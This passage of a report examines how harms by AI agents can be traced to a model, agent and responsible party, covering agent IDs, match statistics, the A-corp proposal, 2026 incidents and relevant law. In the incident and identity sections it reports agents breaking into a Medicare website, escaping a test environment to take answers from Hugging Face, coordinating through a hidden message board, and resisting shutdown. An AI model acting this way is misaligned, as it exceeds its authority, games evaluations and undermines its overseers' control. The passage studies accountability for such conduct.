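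Companies have started to sell partial solutions. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that controls agents' identity and access while they run, with optional hardware monitoring. Otsuka and colleagues found that competing products use incompatible credentials, so one company's system may not recognise another's agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (August 2026) reported that US agencies also did not yet have a unified system for identifying AI agents.

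### Objections to agent IDs

The main objection to IDs is that they could make people much easier to track. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The request reveals far more than a visit to an airline's website would. If the agent uses one ID everywhere, different companies could combine what they know about its user.

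*Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that an ID does not have to reveal the user's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The ID could also show only that a real person is responsible for the agent. For more privacy, agents could use a different identifier with each service.

This last measure would protect privacy but weaken accountability somewhat. IDs are partly meant to help detect an agent that harms several companies, which requires connecting its visits to them. Flanagan worries that services will be able to make that connection. An intermediary could keep the list of matching identifiers and open it only for an investigation, but users would then depend on the intermediary's security and on strict rules about who can request access. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* accepts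 that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that some uses of agents should not require a link to a person.

IDs can also help attackers. Leaked activity records could show which agents handle large payments and which websites they visit, so an attacker would know where to hide malicious instructions. Keeping IDs secret offers only limited protection, because a website may be able to recognise the model from its clicks, as Lugoloobi and colleagues showed. But clicks would not reveal whose money the agent controls, so it makes sense for an ID to disclose as little as possible by default.

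A stolen ID may be worse than none because it points to an innocent party. Short expiry times and keys held in hardware reduce the risk. Investigators can also treat a valid credential as evidence only that someone used the key, and check the logs to find out who.

People could trust the certificates attached to an ID more than they should. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. The paper proposes outside supervision of certifiers and openness about how they work.

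Finally, a criminal can run an agent without an ID. Services could refuse such agents or limit what they can do. This is fairly easy for a service that deals only with agents. A bank's public website also has human customers, who have no agent ID, so the bank would first have to work out which visitors are agents. Kang and colleagues' classifier could help, even though it cannot tell one copy of an agent from another.

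## What can a match prove about who is responsible?

A match can show that a particular model was probably involved in an incident, but not who was at fault. Even the link to the model may be weak if the examiner found the match by searching through many candidates.

### From source to fault

Suppose an examiner proves that Calder's service was running Heron-Ledger when agent 17 changed the roofing firm's bank details. That match fits several explanations equally well. Northfield may have trained Heron to follow any instruction it comes across in a document. Quantization or Calder's fine-tuning may have made the model less reliable with bank details. Ashdown may have been reckless to let an agent change those details without asking anyone.

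To choose between them, the examiner can rerun the incident many times, changing one component at a time. These results are invented:

| Setup | Runs out of 100 in which the bank details changed |
|---|---|
| Everything as it was on Tuesday | 46 |
| Last week's full-precision weights | 44 |
| Heron-Legal's weights | 5 |
| Hidden instructions removed from the invoice | 0 |
| Human approval required, and refused | 0 |

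The difference between 46 and 44 could easily be chance, so quantization was probably not the cause. Calder's fine-tuning looks like part of the problem, although the examiner should test a third derivative in case the legal publisher had made Heron-Legal unusually cautious. But removing the fraudster's instructions or requiring approval would also have prevented the loss. The experiment therefore identifies several causes, and a court has to decide which party had a duty to act differently, based partly on the contracts and what each company knew. If Calder had warned its customers never to let an agent change bank details unsupervised, Ashdown's position would be much worse.

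Some harms have no single faulty component. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. If Ashdown's agent and a supplier's agent each followed reasonable rules but together produced a wrong payment, identifying both models perfectly would not settle who was at fault.

### Searching a large pool

Now suppose the examiner doesn't know which model the service runs and compares it with 1,000 candidates. One of them is the source, and nothing favours any candidate beforehand. The test recognises the true source 99% of the time and has a false match rate of 1%. If t is the first rate, f is the second and N is the number of candidates, the probability that a matched candidate is the source is

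t ÷ [t + (N − 1) × f] = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 999 × 0.01) = 9%.

The probability is so low because the 999 wrong candidates together produce about ten false matches. If a test recognises only 25% of true sources at the same false match rate, as LLMmap did on LeaFBench, a matched candidate has a 2.4% chance of being the source. Both results are still useful for drawing up a shortlist, since each candidate started with a 0.1% chance.

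The 9% applies when the examiner knows only that this one candidate matched. The results for the other candidates can change it. If the examiner tested all 1,000 and only three matched, each of the three would be about 32% likely to be the source, assuming the test's errors on different models are independent. If 20 matched, each would be about 5% likely. The court therefore needs to know how many candidates matched.

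The source may also be missing from the list. If there was only a 50% chance that it was among the 1,000 candidates, a match on one of them raises that candidate's probability of being the source to about 4.7%.

To reach 95% with this pool, a test that finds 99% of true sources would need a false match rate of about 1 in 19,000. Showing that a test is that reliable would take more than 57,000 independent comparisons without an error, far more than any published test of weights has made.

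Siblings create a different problem. Suppose Heron-Ledger has 20 siblings among the 1,000 candidates, and the test matches all 21 models equally well whichever of them is the source. After a match on Heron-Ledger, the probability that the source is somewhere in this family is

(21 × 0.99) ÷ (21 × 0.99 + 979 × 0.01) = 68%.

Heron-Ledger's share of that is only 3.2%. Even a test that never matched an unrelated model could not raise the share above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The twin brothers posed the same difficulty, since a face match had a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 for them.

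Arbel and colleagues cite a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. If a court applied that solution to 21 sibling models from different companies, 20 innocent companies would have to pay.

### Adding a log or a second test

Other evidence can rescue a weak match. In the search of 1,000 unrelated candidates, these additions would change the original 9% as follows:

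| Evidence added to the first match | Probability that the candidate is the source |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| A deployment log that narrows the pool to ten models | 92% |
| An independent second test, as good as the first | 91% |
| A second test that repeats half of the first test's false matches | 16% |
| A second test that repeats all of them | 9% |

The log helps by removing 990 candidates that could have produced false matches. The second test helps by checking the candidates that passed the first one. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so 99 × 99 gives 9,801. In general, though, the second test's contribution is

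After a first test has matched, the likelihood ratio for a match on a second test is P(second test matches, given that the first did and the source is the same) ÷ P(second test matches, given that the first did and the source is different).

The false match rate that matters for the second test is therefore its rate among models that falsely matched on the first. Two tests of the same signal tend to produce false matches on the same models. Standard-deviation curves and spectral traces, for example, measure nearly the same thing, so an examiner who multiplied their likelihood ratios would be counting one piece of evidence twice. Tests that look quite different can also produce false matches for the same reason. If two companies trained their models on the same text, that shared text may cause a false match both when an examiner compares the models' answers and when an examiner compares their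 activations.

An examiner can measure the overlap by running the second test on the first test's false matches, but this search would produce only about ten. Even if the second test rejects all ten, it could repeat as many as 26% of the first test's errors. On that pessimistic assumption, the second match multiplies the odds by about 4 rather than 99, which leaves the candidate's probability at 27%.

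Even ten tests that match every member of Heron's family would leave each of the 21 members with a 1 in 21 chance of being the model responsible. A deployment log that recorded a hash of the weights could identify which one was running.

That only works if the log contains the right fields. OpenAI reported a fault in its audit logs that affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of API keys. The company could not restore the "actor" field, which contains details such as the user, the key or service account, and the IP address. A customer investigating one of those events might learn when a key was created but not who created it.

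### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. Thin identity ties each of an AI's actions to a human principal, the person or company it acts for. An agent ID linked to Ashdown would do this. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize it directly.

A thick identity need not correspond to one set of weights or one running copy. Arbel and colleagues explain this with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law needs to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, Anna might confess to everything and give Betty her money before a court could seize it. Only punishing both would deter them,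 so the law should treat them as one agent.

By this standard, Ashdown's forty agents might count as one agent if they pursued a common goal, or as forty if each pursued only its own task. No test described so far could settle that, because a fingerprint or a log can show where an action came from but not whose goal it served. Arbel and colleagues point to experiments by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down more often when told that the computer held their only copy. They take this as a sign that the survival of other copies matters to some models. But the warning might have changed the models' behaviour simply because it was more dramatic.

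Arbel and colleagues think the law will need thick identity because holding only people liable leaves gaps. A principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful principal may be unable to foresee what an agent will do, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of using one. They compare relying on human liability alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for a murder by an employee but not the employee.

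### The A-corp proposal

One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and the public keys needed to check its signatures. The owners would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anything done with a valid key would legally be the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp could not use a subordinate AI's misbehaviour as a defence.

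The roofer could then sue Ashdown's A-corp without finding out which agent had sent the money. Under the proposal, a victim would have no legal need to tell identical copies apart, but Ashdown would still want to know which agent had failed so that it could fix the fault.

The claim that A-corps would also provide thick identity depends on a longer argument:

1. AI agents pursue goals and change their behaviour when the costs change.
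2. They need resources to achieve those goals, above all computing power.
3. If the law makes A-corps the normal way for AIs to hold resources, an AI manager stands to lose them when its A-corp breaks the law.
4. The manager will therefore give important permissions only to AIs that share its goals.
5. Managers that choose badly will waste their resources or lose them in court, and their A-corps will fail.
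6. The surviving A-corps will each behave like a single agent with coherent goals, and legal penalties will influence them.

The argument probably depends most on the third step. Arbel and colleagues doubt that companies would adopt A-corps widely enough by choice, since some would prefer anonymity and accident victims never choose which AI they deal with. They want the law eventually to require registration and to make businesses check credentials, perhaps starting with areas such as finance and healthcare. But someone can run an open-weight model on their own computers, and an agent can use its owner's bank account. Unless the law blocked most such routes, an AI could get resources without putting an A-corp's assets at risk.

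The fifth step takes time and works best when failures are small. Seizing assets deters an agent only if it has enough assets to seize. Owners would normally have limited liability, so an A-corp holding £50,000 could leave the roofer £130,000 short. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already hold owners liable if they provide too little capital, mix their own money with the company's, or use the company to hide fraud, and that lawmakers could extend those rules. They also promise to address one-off catastrophes and criminals who switch identities, but their answers to objections don't include a separate reply to either.

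They do answer the complaint that the proposal treats software as if it had human desires. They say their argument requires only that AIs behave in ways that tend to bring about certain results, not that they feel fear or satisfaction. That is a fair reply about consciousness, but the evidence that an agent will reliably respond to legal penalties is still thin. In their simulation, language models adjust to changing payoffs, which is quite different from a company operating for years under threat of being sued.

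Another worry is that an AI might behave well until it had enough money and power to do harm, and that an A-corp would help it get them. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts could at least see and confiscate an A-corp's assets. Other A-corps that benefited from a stable legal order would also have reason to oppose such an AI. AIs could also come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues argue that the wealth from automation will otherwise flow to a few technology companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This depends on governments keeping enough power to do so, and whether they would is part of what is in dispute.

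### Is tracing an action to a person enough?

Many legal scholars would stop at thin identity. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AIs cause harm. They also cite Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who argue that existing technical and commercial systems already constrain agents and that responsibility should stay with people and the companies that deploy the agents. Lynn LoPucki goes further and would ban businesses run by algorithms, believing they would mostly be useful for crime. The reply to LoPucki is that governments could control access to markets and computing power, making it harder for A-corps to hide in countries with weak rules.

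Thin identity seems to be enough in the roofer's case. Calder and Ashdown could each have prevented the loss, and both can be sued. Agent 17 may already have stopped running, so penalising it would achieve little. The case for thick identity is stronger for an agent that runs for years, controls its own money and makes decisions that nobody reviews. Maarten Herbosch argues that present agents need too much human guidance to justify making them legal persons. Arbel and colleagues call this observation dated, but their own proposal is mostly for agents more independent than those in use when they wrote it.

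### Who traced the incidents of 2026

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
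| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI itself traced the breach in a review of what it called billions of past evaluation and training runs. The timeline includes no sign that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before the email arrived. The agency then confirmed that the weakness existed, but this did not confirm that OpenAI's agent had exploited it. OpenAI offered to provide evidence for its account.

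The records were evidently detailed enough to reconstruct one agent's actions. The agent had been asked to research medical spending, and it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then turned to the Medicare site, where it found a way to run commands without a password. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

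The late review caused part of the delay, but 29 days also passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. The company sent that email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it waited almost 36 hours. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports the prime minister's criticism of the company. OpenAI later apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

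News reports differ even on the number of agents. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) and Information Age describe a single agent, while Kobie refers to several. The number hardly matters for deciding who should answer for the breach. OpenAI had developed the model and was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public products, so it filled the roles that Northfield, Calder and Ashdown divide between them. If a customer had been running the agent on a modified open-weight model, no single company would have held all the records.

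Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* reports that, after the July breach, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials before OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment with some safeguards reduced. The models found a way onto the internet and then took the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database.

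OpenAI had received warnings before that. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Another team had seen an agent using the board a month earlier. The agents also reached other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the computing company Modal Labs. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

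In this case staff identified the source quickly but still failed to prevent harm, because they misjudged how serious the problem was. The message board also makes it harder to assign the act to one instance. If one agent posted a way around a barrier and another used it, investigators would need the board's contents as well as each agent's log.

In September, OpenAI published six incidents, the first under its new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company was also introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October it published four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

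Outsiders therefore learned who was responsible largely because OpenAI searched its own records and told them. A registry of agent credentials would probably not have changed that, because an agent that breaks in through a software flaw does not need to present a credential.

### What the law requires

No country had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed five major jurisdictions in April 2026. They found that the European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority. The United States had no federal law on AI identity, and Japan's AI law imposed no binding obligations.

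Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not paying contractors' invoices, so Ashdown may have no duty under these articles to keep the log that identifies agent 17.

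The Act is also vague about what most logs must contain. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record when each search took place, which database it used, which input led to a match and who checked the result. The Act has no comparable requirement that logs identify the agent instance or the exact version of the weights.

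Other rules concern content labelling. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. A label could tell the roofer that an AI wrote an email, but it would not have to identify the agent. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent following the EU's rules could still break China's.

California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify how to attribute such an evasion when millions of instances share the same weights. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the case for it.

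Older laws, which in many countries require banks to verify who their customers are, might help the roofer more than any of these. Arbel and colleagues use them as the model for thin identity. The banks' records may reveal who opened the account that received the £180,000. They would contain nothing about the agent, but they could lead to the fraudster.

### How an expert should word a finding

How often a true source matches is different from how likely a matched candidate is to be the source. An examiner who writes "the test is 99% accurate, so there is a 99% chance that Calder's service runs Heron-Ledger" confuses the two. The examiner should report the likelihood ratio and leave the court to combine it with contracts, testimony and other evidence. If the examiner has already used a deployment log to narrow the pool of candidates, they have to disclose this in the report, or the court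 may count the log twice.

For the search that included Heron-Ledger's siblings, a sound finding might read:

"I compared Calder's service with 1,000 models, and 31 matched. These include Heron-Ledger and its 20 known siblings, which this test cannot tell apart. A match with Heron-Ledger is about 99 times more likely if the service runs a member of that family than if it runs an unrelated model. I have not tested any models beyond those 1,000. These results do not show which agent acted or who was at fault."

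Other kinds of evidence call for similar limits:

| Evidence | What the expert can say | Where the expert should abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that match Heron's, with no siblings tested | The model belongs to Heron's lineage | Which derivative it is |
| Answers that resemble Heron's, with no controls trained on similar data | The service behaves like Heron | Whether it descends from Heron |
| An email that any of the forty agents could have written | It is consistent with Ashdown's agents | Which agent wrote it |
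| A valid signature made with agent 17's key | Someone or something used that key | Whether agent 17 did |
| A watermark in a text | The text carries the mark | Whether the provider's model wrote it, if forgery is plausible |

The last row reflects a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) that fairly simple manipulation can remove, forge or degrade such marks. An expert should also abstain when a score falls between the ranges for related and unrelated models, when the version that ran at the time no longer exists, or when nobody has measured the test's errors on the alternative the accused company proposes. In the last case, the expert can still describe the resemblance but has no basis for a likelihood ratio.

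An inconclusive result should not be treated as "no match". A test that could not read a compressed file provides no evidence that the model is original. Error rates should also account for inconclusive results. If a test gives an answer in 40 of 100 cases and 39 of those answers are correct, its supplier can advertise 97.5% accuracy, but an investigator with a new case has only a 39% chance of getting a correct answer.
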